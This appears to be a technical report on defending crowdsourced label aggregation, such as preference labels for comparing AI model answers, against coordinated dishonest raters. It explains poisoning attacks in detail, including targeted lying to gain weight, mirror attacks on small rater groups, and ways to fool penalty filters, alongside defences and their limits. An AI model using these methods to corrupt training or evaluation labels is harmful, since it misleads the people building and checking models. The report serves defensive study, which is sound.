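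SubPac is "black-box" in a narrower sense than in Tahmasebian and colleagues' classification. The attacker doesn't know the aggregation method, but in the main experiments sees every honest label. Chen and colleagues also tested SubPac against weighted majority voting with access to the labels on only 30% of items and at most five attackers. It flipped fewer than 2% of correct labels on every dataset, and only 0.16% on the tweets. Chen and colleagues call this effective because it beat the earlier attacks, but comparing these results with the table suggests that hiding raters' answers from one another protects a company much better than hiding its aggregation method. The attackers' accounts also labelled fewer items in this experiment, which partly explains the drop.

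Attackers can also score about as well as honest raters on a short test. Chen and colleagues gave every rater ten gold questions drawn at random from the items. SubPac's accounts scored higher than honest raters on the tweets (87% against 80%) and the products (91% against 79%). They scored lower on the other two datasets by about nine percentage points, which is less than one question out of the ten.

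### Numerical ratings

Averages are vulnerable in a similar way. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* attacks two methods for numerical ratings, CRH and GTM, both of which trust raters more when their past ratings are close to the consensus. In CRH, the weight of rater $i$ is

$$w_i=\ln\frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the sum of the squared distances between the rater's ratings and the consensus. As with log-odds weights, there is no upper limit, and a rater who matches the consensus ever more closely gains ever more weight.

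The attackers answer like honest raters on target items whose results they are unlikely to change, which raises their weight on the other targets. When attackers made up 20% of the raters, they appeared more reliable than honest raters under both methods, with higher weights under CRH and lower estimated variances under GTM.

In the earlier result for texts rated from −100 to 100, 10% attackers typically moved the consensus by about 10 points. Much of that shift probably came from the weights. Ten honest raters scored each text, so the 10% limit allowed only one attacker per target. If all eleven ratings counted equally, the attacker's rating would have to be about 106 points from the consensus to move it that far. But the attack had to stay within the range of the honest ratings.

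Two defences reduced the damage. The first is the median of weighted group averages described earlier. For each item, it sorts raters by the values they gave, then divides them into groups. Attackers who give similar extreme values therefore tend to land in the same group, where they can have little effect on the median. This protection weakens as the number of attackers grows. On a dataset of weather forecasts with 30% attackers, the average squared error was still 14.57, which corresponds to a typical error of a little under 4 degrees.

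The other defence removes the raters whose absence would change the estimates most, and it reduced the error further. But it assumes the company knows an attack is under way and how many attackers there are, which the median doesn't require. Influence is also a poor sign of dishonesty in a small crowd, where removing one honest expert could change many estimates.

The experiments tested both defences against false ratings designed to attack undefended CRH or GTM. SubPac's results show that such tests can mislead, because an attack designed for one method may do almost nothing against another. An attacker who knew about the defences might do more damage than these experiments suggest.

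### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly repeats the favourable half of Tahmasebian and colleagues' finding. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) simulated crowds in which up to 40% of raters were adversarial. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error, while majority voting degraded sharply. All the methods still ranked the AI systems being evaluated with more than 98.8% accuracy, so a ranking can be accurate even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. Like Dawid–Skene, their own method assumes that raters err independently, and they acknowledge that shared biases or social influence may violate this assumption.

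In the simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, two of the twelve raters were adversaries and each item received five labels. Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the labels and majority voting 87.3%, a lead of 7 percentage points. When mediocre raters replaced the adversaries, the lead fell to about 3 points, so much of Dawid–Skene's advantage came from recognising two raters who were consistently worse than chance.

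*BayesJudge* (2026) reports an even easier case, in which a rater answers "A" on every item. A Bayesian model with a confusion matrix for each rater identified the pattern almost perfectly, and its average uncertainty about the items barely changed. None of these three simulations includes a rater who is honest except on chosen items, so their good results don't apply to the marketing agency.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports a much less reassuring result, although it studies X's algorithm, which differs from the methods above. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its decisions. In simulations where bad raters marked down every helpful note they saw, without coordinating, the filter worked well until they made up about 12% of all raters. Beyond that, they shifted the consensus enough for the filter to miss them, and no helpful notes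 were published. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm withheld over 40% of helpful notes, so it may have less margin for bad raters than a labelling job would.

### What a test should report

The most important figure is accuracy on the target items, with and without the attack. If those items have no agreed true label, it is the number of target labels that the attack changes. The company should repeat the test with different accounts as attackers and, where possible, different target items, because a single run gives an imprecise estimate. If 5 of 100 target labels change, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

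The company should also compare the attackers' share of the weight on the target items with their share of the labels there, to see how much the method has amplified their influence. In the seven-rater example, the two attackers cast 29% of the votes but hold 46% of the total weight. The company should list any accounts with negative weights separately, because the method counts their answers in reverse.

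Tahmasebian and colleagues use a different measure, recognisability, which compares each attacker's estimated accuracy with its true accuracy over all items. It is useful against untargeted attackers but can miss a targeted one. An account that lies on 2 of 200 items might have a true accuracy of 0.89 and an estimated accuracy of 0.90. The aggregation method would score 0.99 out of 1 for recognising this attacker, even if both lies had succeeded.

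The last measurement is the number of attacking accounts needed to flip labels. Methods can hold steady and then fail suddenly, so a good result with 25 attacking accounts is little evidence of what would happen with 40. The company should increase the number in steps and record both the smallest number that flips more than the tolerated share of target labels and the number at which the whole consensus fails. It should report the attackers' share of labels with both numbers, because SubPac's accounts made up only 3% of accounts on the product data but supplied 45% of the labels.

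All three measurements depend on tailoring the attack to the method under test. If the company adds a cap, a filter or a median, it should redesign the attack with that defence in place.

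## Filtering raters by conflict, and the limit on any filter

Attack tests cover only the attacks that people thought to try. Jagabathula and colleagues asked instead how much damage the worst possible attack could do, whichever aggregation method the company uses. They also designed two filters, which are the basis of MV-Soft and MV-Hard in the comparison above.

Each filter gives every rater a penalty, removes the raters with the highest penalties and passes the remaining labels to a method such as majority voting or EM. It needs no model of how attackers behave, but it assumes that most raters are honest, so that an attacker's answers will conflict with other raters' answers unusually often.

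### The soft penalty

Both filters ignore items on which all raters agree, because those items reveal no difference between raters. On each disputed item, the soft penalty charges one point to each side, and the raters on that side share it equally. On a 4–1 split, the four pay 0.25 each and the dissenter pays 1. If $n_j(x)$ raters gave item $j$ the label $x$, and $D_i$ is the set of disputed items that rater $i$ labelled, the rater's penalty is

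$$\text{pen}_i=\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\frac{1}{n_j(x_{ij})}.$$

The penalty is an average because a total would punish people for labelling a lot.

Without attackers, more accurate raters can expect lower penalties, as long as average accuracy is above one half. With five labels per item and an average accuracy of 0.8, the formula that Jagabathula and colleagues derive gives a rater of accuracy $p$ an expected penalty of about $0.67-0.42p$. (Their analysis also counts unanimous items, which they found made little difference.)

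The soft penalty can also catch lazy raters who give every item the same answer. A simple ban on everyone who always answers "1" can remove honest raters who happened to see only items whose correct answer is 1. Suppose 10 lazy raters who always answer "1" and 40 honest raters label every item, while another 200 honest raters label only items whose correct answer is 1. The ban removes all 200. The soft penalty doesn't affect them, because raters disagree only on items whose correct answer is 0. On each of those items, the penalty is 1/10 for each lazy rater and 1/40 for each of the 40 honest raters.

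Lazy accounts are harder to catch when the answer they always give is usually right. In a job with five labels per item, where 90% of raters are honest and honest raters are right 80% of the time, accounts that always answer "1" get higher penalties on average than honest raters only if fewer than 72% of the items are truly 1. If 75% are, these accounts get lower penalties on average than honest raters, even though they are right only 75% of the time.

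A targeted attacker working alone barely raises its own penalty. If an account lies on two of its 200 comparisons (1%) and otherwise matches honest raters with an accuracy of 0.8, its expected penalty rises by about 0.003, while chance typically moves a rater's penalty by about 0.015. MV-Soft did well against the simple targeted attack described above, but those accounts lied on 10% or 20% of the items.

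### When attackers outnumber honest raters on every item

Splitting the penalty among raters who agree lets a bloc lower each member's penalty by adding accounts. Suppose $r$ honest raters label each item and are always right, and $k$ attacking accounts label every item wrongly. Each honest rater's penalty is $1/r$ and each attacker's is $1/k$. With five honest raters per item and six attackers, each honest rater's penalty is 0.2 and each attacker's is 0.167. A company that removes the six accounts with the highest penalties will remove six honest people and keep every attacker.

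Skipping the filter doesn't help, because majority voting and EM get every item wrong in this case, as mentioned earlier. In Jagabathula and colleagues' proof (Lemma 13), EM starts from vote shares, which in the example give the false label a probability of 6/11, or 0.55. The first M-step therefore estimates the attackers' accuracy at 0.55 and the honest raters' at 0.45. Every honest label now counts as weak evidence for the opposite answer, so all eleven labels favour the false answer, and its probability rises to 0.88, then to almost 1 after another round.

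Six accounts could outvote a pool of 250 honest raters who never make a mistake, if only five of the 250 label each comparison. An honest majority of accounts therefore doesn't protect the labels unless honest raters are also the majority on each comparison. To outvote them on all 10,000 comparisons, each of the six accounts has to label every one. If the platform limited accounts to 200 labels, the attacker would need 300 accounts to put six false labels on every comparison.

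### The hard penalty

For each disputed item, the hard penalty gives a full point to one rater on each side, so a bloc can't split that point among its members. The method chooses these raters to spread the points as evenly as possible. A rater's penalty is their total number of points.

This even spread is called an optimal semi-matching. Harvey, Ladner and colleagues (2005), in *Semi-Matchings for Bipartite Graphs and Load Balancing*, developed it for assigning jobs to machines when each machine can run only some of the jobs. A rater with $d$ points adds $1+2+\dots+d=d(d+1)/2$ to a total, and the optimal choice has the lowest total. Each extra point adds more than the one before, so concentrating points on one rater raises the total. Harvey and colleagues prove that a choice is optimal exactly when no chain of swaps could move a point from one rater to another who has at least two fewer.

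In the example below, every true label is 1. Four honest raters each label one or two items correctly, and attackers X and Y label all four items wrongly.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Soft penalty | Hard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0.75 | 1 |
| Honest B | – | 1 | – | – | 0.50 | 1 |
| Honest C | – | – | 1 | – | 1.00 | 1 |
| Honest D | – | – | – | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
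| Attacker X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Attacker Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |

Only A can take the point for the label 1 on item 1, but either A or B can take it on item 2. If A took both points, the cost would be 3. Giving the item 2 point to B lowers the cost to 2. X and Y must split the four points for the false labels, so they get two each.

Jagabathula and colleagues also turn the hard penalty into an aggregation method. For each item, the method compares the two raters who took the points and chooses the label of the one with the lower penalty, or tosses a coin if their penalties are equal. Here it gets all four items right, while majority voting gets items 1, 3 and 4 wrong and ties on item 2.

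The method works in this example because two accounts shared the penalty points for four false labels, while four honest raters shared the points for the true ones. If a single honest rater had labelled all four items, that rater's penalty would have been 4, and the consensus would have been wrong on every item.

### Attackers that mirror honest raters

Jagabathula and colleagues prove in their Theorem 14 that no aggregation method can fully protect items that depend on a few honest raters, if the method uses only the table of labels and gives the same answer when the raters' names are shuffled. They assume that honest raters are always right, so every error comes from the attackers.

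With $k$ accounts, the attackers look for the largest set of items rated by at most $k$ honest raters in total. Each account then copies one of those raters, reversing the rater's labels on the chosen items and repeating them on all others. The table shows one honest rater and the account that copies that rater when the attackers choose items 1 and 2.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
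| **If the truth is** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest rater | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **If the truth is** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest rater | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both cases the company sees one row reading 1, 0, 1 and another reading 0, 1, 1. It can't tell which row came from the honest rater, so its method must output the same labels for items 1 and 2 whichever truth holds. Every label that is right in one case is wrong in the other. For a chosen set of $|T|$ items, the errors in the two cases add up to $|T|$, so the method makes at least $|T|/2$ errors in one of them. Writing $H(T)$ for the honest raters who labelled at least one item in $T$, the guaranteed damage is

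$$L=\tfrac12\,\max\{\,|T| : |H(T)|\le k\,\}.$$

The two cases are equally hard for a filter. If it bans the wrong group, it removes the honest raters whom the attackers copied and keeps the attackers.

Theorem 14 gives only a lower bound on the damage from the worst attack, and Lemma 13 shows that the damage can be far greater with majority voting or EM. The attack also requires the accounts to label the same items as the honest raters they copy. The company could tell the two cases apart if it already knew some of the right answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) takes this approach.

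### How assignment changes the limit

The size of $L$ depends on how many items are labeled by only a small group of honest raters. Suppose the same five honest raters label a batch of 500 comparisons, and no other honest raters do. Five attacking accounts can give the opposite label on every comparison. All 500 are then in doubt, and any method will get at least 250 wrong under one of the two possible sets of true labels.

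If a different random set of five honest raters labels each comparison, five accounts may mirror the raters of only one comparison. Twenty accounts can mirror the raters of four comparisons with no raters in common, which guarantees them two errors. They can mirror more by finding comparisons that share raters. Jagabathula and colleagues show that a large random assignment can keep the number of comparisons in doubt to seven or fewer.

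The company's raters each label 200 comparisons, so they overlap more than that result allows for. But according to a calculation made for this report, the chance that any set of 13 of the 10,000 comparisons has only 20 honest raters in total is below 1%. The table compares ways of assigning the same work to 250 honest raters, with five honest labels on each comparison and 20 attacking accounts added to the pool.

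| Assignment of honest raters | Comparisons in doubt | Guaranteed errors, $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Five random raters for each comparison | 4 to 12 | 2 to 6 |
| Five random raters for each batch of 20 | At least 80 | At least 40 |
| The same five raters for a batch of 200 | 800 | 400 |

Every rater does the same amount of work in all three rows, but the guaranteed damage grows roughly in proportion to the batch size. The company should therefore draw raters separately for each comparison. Batches also help attackers who can't choose their items, because an account assigned to a batch labels the same items as the honest raters there.

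The marketing agency is targeting 100 painkiller comparisons. If the company assigns them at random, about 217 of the 250 raters will label at least one, and the agency would need about that many accounts to put all 100 in doubt. If the company instead gives them to 25 people who label 20 each, the agency's 25 accounts are enough.

That conflicts with the earlier suggestion to give each rater more of the sensitive items. Doing so helps the company estimate accuracy and detect copying, but it also makes the mirror attack easier. A small team is safer if the company knows who its members are and nobody else can label those items, since an attacker then can't add accounts to mirror the members.

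*Adversarial Task Allocation* (2017) studies a related problem, in which an attacker takes over one rater after the requester has assigned the items. The requester must balance label quality against the damage such an attack could do. The solution is a randomised assignment if the attacker has partial knowledge and a fixed one if the knowledge is complete.

### What the hard penalty guarantees

For the aggregation method based on the hard penalty, Jagabathula and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage (Theorem 17). The limit covers the sophisticated adversaries described earlier and has two conditions on honest raters:

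- A fraction $\varepsilon$ of them may make mistakes, and all the others are always right.
- Every item has at least one correct label from an honest rater.

To calculate the limit, first run the optimal semi-matching on the honest labels alone, with one point for each label that an item received. Let $d_1\ge d_2\ge\dots$ be the honest raters' points, from highest to lowest. If there are $h$ honest raters and $k$ attackers, the number of wrong labels is at most

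$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{2k+\varepsilon h} d_i.$$

If at most one attacker gives any correct answers, $k$ replaces $2k$ in the sum. Jagabathula and colleagues conjecture that this smaller limit always holds.

In the company's job, the 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 250 honest raters, so each has 40 points. If those raters never make a mistake, 20 attackers can cause at most $40\times40=1{,}600$ errors, or 800 under the smaller limit. If 10% of honest raters sometimes err, the limit rises by 1,000. If every honest rater sometimes errs, as people comparing model answers surely do, $\varepsilon=1$ and the limit is all 10,000 comparisons. Jagabathula and colleagues say their proof doesn't readily extend to the one-coin model, in which every rater can make mistakes.

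Even with perfect honest raters, the limit does little to protect the painkiller comparisons, because two attackers could cause up to 160 errors, more than the agency needs. Applying the method to those 100 comparisons alone gives a tighter limit. With random assignment, there are enough raters for each comparison's point to go to a different person, so every $d_i$ is at most 1. The agency's 25 accounts could then cause at most 50 errors, or 25 if they lie on every target they label. If the platform also assigns the agency's accounts at random, the agency would hold a majority on fewer than one of the 100 comparisons, so when honest raters never err, controlling who labels what protects those comparisons better than this guarantee does.

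Jagabathula and colleagues describe the method as optimal up to a constant factor, meaning no other method could reduce the worst-case damage by more than a fixed multiple. Their proof requires honest raters to have different numbers of points. When the work is shared evenly, as in the company's job, everyone has the same number, and the method can do much worse than the minimum in Theorem 14.

An attack in the proof of Theorem 17 shows how. Nineteen of the 20 attackers each choose a different honest rater and give the opposite answer on the 40 comparisons for which that rater received the penalty point. The last attacker gives the wrong answer on the other 9,240 comparisons, which makes every comparison disputed and keeps the honest raters' penalties at 40. The nineteen attackers also have 40 points each, so the method chooses at random on 760 comparisons and gets about 380 wrong. Under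 random assignment, the minimum number of errors for any method was 2 to 6.

A limit of 200 labels per account would stop this attack under random assignment, because the last attacker could no longer dispute everything. At most 960 comparisons would be disputed, giving each honest rater about four points, far below the attackers' 40. The limit wouldn't help if comparisons were assigned in batches of 200, with the same five honest raters labeling everything in a batch. Twenty attackers could then mirror the honest raters of four batches, tie on 800 comparisons and win about 400 of them.

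### Removing raters from real datasets

Jagabathula and colleagues tested the filters on five sets of real labels, each from 66 to 386 raters. In one set, raters judged whether a tweet was positive. In two, they judged whether a document was relevant to a topic, and in the other two they answered questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers removed the rater with the highest penalty, recalculated everyone else's penalty and repeated this up to ten times.

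With the hard penalty, accuracy rose by a relative 9.8% on average over six aggregation methods, or about 6.6 percentage points. The table shows each method's average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Method | All raters | After removing up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| EM, two-parameter model | 79.1% | 81.8% |
| KOS | 60.9% | 79.3% |
| KOS, adjusted for uneven workloads | 77.5% | 80.9% |
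| EM with a spectral starting point | 70.4% | 79.3% |
| Minimax conditional entropy | 76.5% | 80.1% |

KOS accounts for much of the average gain. It was designed for jobs in which every rater labels the same number of items, and it did badly on these datasets, where the numbers differ, until the filter removed some raters. EM gained 2.7 points, mostly because its accuracy on one of the document datasets rose from 70.2% to 81.2%.

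A company should expect a smaller gain, because these figures use whichever number of removals from one to ten gave the best accuracy, and finding that number requires the true labels. Across all the numbers tried, removing raters with the hard penalty matched or improved accuracy in 70% of cases and lowered it in the rest.

The experiment shows that the filter can find careless raters. Many of the people it removed had given nearly all their items the same label or had answered without regard to the truth. None of the datasets contained known attackers, so the results can't show how the filter would handle people who lie on chosen items or mirror honest raters.

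A separate simulation did include adversaries, but they either answered at random or always gave the same label. On average, 30 of the 100 raters were adversaries. Of the ten raters that each filter removed, between 70% and 94% were adversaries or honest raters whose measured accuracy was below 85%. The hard penalty did better than the soft one when the adversaries labelled many items, and slightly worse when they labelled few. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a later detection method that groups raters by patterns in their labels, but leaves more advanced adversaries to future work.

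In the tweet data, the filter also removed four raters who were accurate on tweets of one sentiment but not the other. Jagabathula and colleagues suggest that these raters may have judged sentiment differently from everyone else. Before a company bans raters from a preference-labelling job because of their penalties, it should read their answers to see whether they are careless or consistently prefer something that most raters don't.

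## Estimating accuracy when almost half the raters are corrupt

The guarantee for the hard penalty no longer holds once every honest rater makes mistakes. Other researchers assume that honest raters err, and try to estimate every rater's accuracy correctly even if a large minority of raters lie. Their methods start from how often each pair of raters agrees.

### Spectral methods

Karger, Oh and Shah, in *Budget-optimal Crowdsourcing using Low-rank Matrix Approximations*, model a crowd in which a share $q$ of raters are always right and the rest answer at random. (The KOS method in the comparisons above is named after their initials.) They record the labels as +1 and −1 in a table, then give each item and each rater a score so that the products of these scores match the table as closely as possible. The sign of an item's score gives its consensus label, and the raters' scores act as weights.

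If the company assigns items at random and gives everyone the same amount of work, the number of labels it needs per item grows in proportion to $1/q$. Karger and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With majority voting, the number grows in proportion to $1/q^2$. If one rater in ten is reliable, $1/q$ is 10 and $1/q^2$ is 100.

The proof covers raters who answer at random but not coordinated accounts, which can mislead the method because it uses the strongest pattern in the table. If ten honest raters with an accuracy of 0.8 label every item, five accounts that submit identical random labels produce a stronger pattern than the honest raters do. Five copies also made EM follow their labels instead of those of ten honest raters with the same accuracy.

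Ghosh, Kale and McAfee published a related method in 2011. Its error bound holds only if the table of labels is dense, meaning that most raters label most items, according to *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020).

### Agreement, accuracy and covariance

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the raters to depart from the one-coin model in any way. An attacker's chance of error can vary from item to item, and a group of attackers can lie on the same items.

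Write $e_i$ for rater $i$'s chance of error on a particular item and $\varepsilon_i$ for its average over all items, so that $\varepsilon_i=1-p_i$. By the agreement formula given earlier, two raters agree on that item with probability

$$(1-e_i)(1-e_k)+e_ie_k=1-e_i-e_k+2e_ie_k.$$

Averaging over items gives the identity behind their method:

$$P(\text{agree})=1-\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_k+2\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_k+2c_{ik}.$$

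Here $c_{ik}$ is the covariance of the two raters' chances of error. It is positive if they tend to err on the same items. Without this term, the right-hand side is the agreement rate expected of independent raters. A one-coin rater has the same chance of error on every item, so that rater's covariance with anyone else, including an attacker, is zero.

Three one-coin raters are enough to work out everybody's accuracy. Let $s_i=2p_i-1$, the linear weight from the first section. If two raters have no covariance, twice their agreement rate minus one equals $s_is_k$. Suppose raters A, B and C agree at these rates:

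| Pair | Agreement rate | Twice the rate, minus one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives $s_A^2=0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$. Since A is better than chance, $s_A=0.8$ and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. A fourth rater, D, who agrees with A on 86% of items has $s_D=0.72/0.8=0.9$ and an accuracy of 0.95. This works even if D is an attacker, because D's covariance with A is zero.

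*Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) also estimates one-coin accuracies from at most two raters' answers at a time. For the full Dawid–Skene model, its method needs statistics on three raters' answers together.

The company doesn't know which three raters are honest, so Kleindessner and Awasthi's algorithm tries many triples. Each triple implies an accuracy for every rater and a covariance for every pair. The algorithm looks for a solution in which more than half of the raters have almost no covariance with anyone. In a large pool, it can sample triples at random. Each has at least a one-in-eight chance of being entirely honest, so 23 triples give a 95% chance that at least one is.

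### Why half is too many

The guarantee requires at least $n/2+2$ of the $n$ raters to follow the one-coin model and to be better than chance.

| Raters in the pool | One-coin raters needed | Attackers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 50 | 27 | 23 |
| 250 | 127 | 123 |

This is enough because any two solutions that fit the agreement rates must be the same. Each has a group of $n/2+2$ raters without any covariance, so the two groups share at least four members, and three of those members are enough to work out everyone's accuracy.

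When exactly half the raters are corrupt, Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that two different solutions can fit the ratings equally well, even if every rater is better than chance overall. For example, half of a crowd might be right 90% of the time on every item. The other half are also right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items, but they give the opposite answers on the remaining quarter, which lowers their overall accuracy to 70%.

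Two raters agree 82% of the time if they are from the same half, whichever half it is, and 66% of the time if they are from different halves. Swapping the halves leaves the table of agreement rates unchanged, so the table can't be used to tell which half is lying. The labels on individual items don't help either, because the two halves contradict each other on the disputed quarter of items. The mirror attack in the previous section exploits the same symmetry on a smaller set of items.

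### How much the error bound promises

A company has to estimate agreement rates from a limited number of items. Let $\beta$ be the largest error in any pair's estimated rate. If $\beta$ is small enough, Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that the error in every rater's estimated accuracy is at most

$$C\,\beta^{1/4},$$

where $C$ depends on how accurate the honest raters are. If every pair shares $m$ items, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

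$$\beta\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n^2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 20 raters, 95% confidence and 1,000 shared items per pair, this gives $\beta\approx0.07$ and $\beta^{1/4}\approx0.51$. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is almost useless to the company unless $C$ is far below 1. Halving the bound takes 256 times as many shared items, and bringing $\beta^{1/4}$ down to 0.1 would take about 480 million per pair.

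In practice, the method can be much more accurate than the bound guarantees. If the company happened to use three honest raters with an accuracy of 0.8 who shared 1,000 items, chance would typically move each of their estimates by only about 2 percentage points. The bound is much weaker because it has to cover every possible attack. Kleindessner and Awasthi report that their method clearly outperforms existing ones in experiments on synthetic and real data when adversaries are present, but those results are evidence only about the attacks they simulated.

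Neither helps much in the company's job, where two raters share about three comparisons. An agreement rate based on three items can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the formula for $\beta$ gives a value above 1. For real data, the algorithm uses triples of raters in which each pair shares at least ten items or, failing that, three, so it could still produce estimates for this job, but the guarantee would be meaningless.

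### When few raters share items

Even without attackers, whether a company can estimate accuracy from agreement depends on which raters share items. In *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2017) draw a graph with a line between any two raters who rated the same item. They prove that, with enough data, the agreement rates determine everyone's accuracy only if the graph is in one piece and contains a loop with an odd number of raters.

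The triple A, B and C is the shortest such loop. Suppose instead that the raters form two teams and share items only with members of the other team. Doubling every $s_i$ in one team and halving it in the other then leaves all the products unchanged, so the company can't tell a strong team paired with a weak one from two mediocre teams.

Ma and Olshevsky add attackers to this setting. They arrange the products $s_is_k$ in a matrix with one row and one column per rater. Without attackers, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix. An attacker can corrupt its entire row and column, while the entries for pairs of honest raters stay correct up to sampling error. The algorithm fills in the honest part as follows:

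1. Start with a guess of $s_k$ for every rater.
2. For each rater $i$, divide every known product $s_is_k$ by the current guess of $s_k$. Each rater who shares items with $i$ then provides a separate estimate of $s_i$.
3. Discard up to $F$ estimates above the current value of $s_i$ and up to $F$ below it, starting with the most extreme, and average the rest.
4. Use the new values to update the guesses in the same way, and repeat.

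$F$ is the largest number of attackers that the company expects among the raters who share items with any one person. Suppose five honest partners put a rater's $s_i$ at 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63, and two attackers both put it at 0.95. A plain average would be 0.70. If $F=2$ and the current value lies in the middle of the list, the algorithm discards the two highest and two lowest estimates, and the remaining three average 0.61. Any attacker's estimate that survives this step must lie within the range of the honest ones, so it can't do much harm.

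(The algorithm needs positive numbers, so it works with absolute values and decides afterwards which raters are worse than chance.)

### The condition on shared items

Ma and Olshevsky prove that the algorithm recovers the honest raters' accuracies exactly when the graph is "$2F+1$-robust". Roughly, this means that for any two separate groups of raters, at least one group contains someone who shares items with $2F+1$ or more raters outside it. After the algorithm discards $F$ estimates from each end, at least one outsider's estimate remains to correct the group. Otherwise, two groups could each settle on values that are consistent within the group but conflict with the other group's.

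This condition is stricter than Kleindessner and Awasthi's. Even if every pair of raters shares items, splitting the pool into equal halves gives each rater only $n/2$ partners in the other half. So $2F+1$ can't exceed $n/2$, which limits attackers to about a quarter of the pool.

For graphs with random connections, Ma and Olshevsky derive a tolerated share of attackers of roughly

$$\frac{1}{2\ln\ln n}.$$

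The share falls towards zero as the pool grows, but so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion raters, which the paper describes as a healthy proportion. But the derivation assumes $n$ is very large. For 250 raters the formula gives 29%, which exceeds the limit of about a quarter that applies even when everyone shares items. A company should therefore check the condition on its own graph instead of relying on the formula.

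The theorem also assumes that the entries for honest pairs are exact, which creates a trade-off between having more partners and sharing more items with each. In the company's job, each rater labels 200 comparisons, and four other people label each one, so the number of partners multiplied by the number of items shared with each is always 800. The last column of the table assumes raters with an accuracy of 0.8.

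| Items shared with each partner | Partners per rater | Typical chance error in an agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 249 | 26 percentage points |
| 50 | 16 | 7 points |
| 200 | 4 | 3 points |

More items per pair make the agreement rates more precise, but every rater also needs at least $2F+1$ partners. With 16 partners, $F$ can't exceed 7, and with 4 it can't exceed 1.

### Results with simulated attackers

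Ma and Olshevsky compared their algorithm with twelve others on 17 public datasets, in which they turned randomly chosen raters into attackers. Theirs had the lowest error on all but one dataset, whose ordinary raters seemed unreliable. On five of the larger datasets, it was the only method that could handle attacks by around half of the raters, far more than the theorem covers. It was not always the best method on the original data without attackers, so if nobody attacked, a company using it could get less accurate results than with another method.

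In synthetic data with varied attack strategies, the attackers who caused the most errors overall answered some items correctly, but fewer than half, coordinated closely, and occupied central positions in the graph.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about the attackers' own scores. It covers only the rows and columns of honest raters, but a weighted vote needs a weight for everyone. Suppose an attacker can see other people's answers and always repeats the majority answer of five honest raters, each with an accuracy of 0.8. The attacker is right 94% of the time but agrees with each of the five on 81% of items. A rater who never made a mistake would agree with each of them on only 80%. Judged by agreement with honest raters, the attacker therefore appears perfect, and an uncapped log-odds weight would be infinite.

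Kleindessner and Awasthi exclude this attack by assuming that raters answer independently once the item is fixed. In their model, attackers can plan which items to lie on but can't copy an honest rater's accidental mistakes.

### Detecting attackers as a group

The two previous methods use the one-coin model. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, by Traganitis and Giannakis, uses the full Dawid–Skene model, in which each rater has a table of error rates. With $K$ possible labels, the agreement rate of two honest raters is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of $K^2$ numbers, one list for each rater. The agreement rates of honest raters therefore follow a simpler pattern than those of attackers who coordinate.

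The method has four steps:

- It separates the table of agreement rates into a part with a simple pattern and a part with a few irregular entries.
- It tries to write each rater's column of agreement rates as a combination of other raters' columns, then divides the raters into two groups according to who helps to explain whom.
- It decides which group is honest, either by choosing the larger one or by choosing the one that contains a rater whom the company already trusts.
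- It runs Dawid–Skene on the other group alone and adds the result to the honest group's labels, as if the suspected attackers were a single extra rater.

Traganitis and Giannakis call the last step heuristic. It usefully reduces a large bloc to one vote without discarding its answers entirely. The formula for honest agreement rates follows from the model, but no theorem shows that the grouping step will separate attackers from honest raters, an analysis they leave to future work.

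In principle, the method needs at least $K^2 + 1$ honest raters, where $K$ is the number of labels. For two labels that means five, so a pool of 250 could contain 245 attackers if the company trusted one honest rater. The paper doesn't prove that the method would succeed under those conditions, and it assumes that the attackers don't see honest raters' answers.

The experiments include two kinds of attacker. Both give the same wrong answer as their accomplices on a chosen fraction of items. On the rest, the first kind always answers correctly, while the second makes independent mistakes, as honest raters do. The first kind is easy to notice because these attackers agree with each other on every item they have both rated.

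Attackers who imitate honest mistakes were harder to find. In a simulated crowd of 60 raters, 30% of them attackers, the method put everyone in one group when the attackers lied on only a small share of the items, so it found no attack. Detection became accurate when they lied on a large share. In the tests on six real datasets, attackers lied on 50% or 90% of the items, so the good results there are little evidence that the method can detect accounts that lie on 1%.

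### What a correct estimate leaves exposed

Rater D in the example above has an accuracy of 0.95. D could be an excellent rater who makes occasional mistakes, or an attacker who is right on 95% of items and always lies on the other 5%. Either way, D agrees with A on 86% of items, and the method correctly estimates D's accuracy at 0.95.

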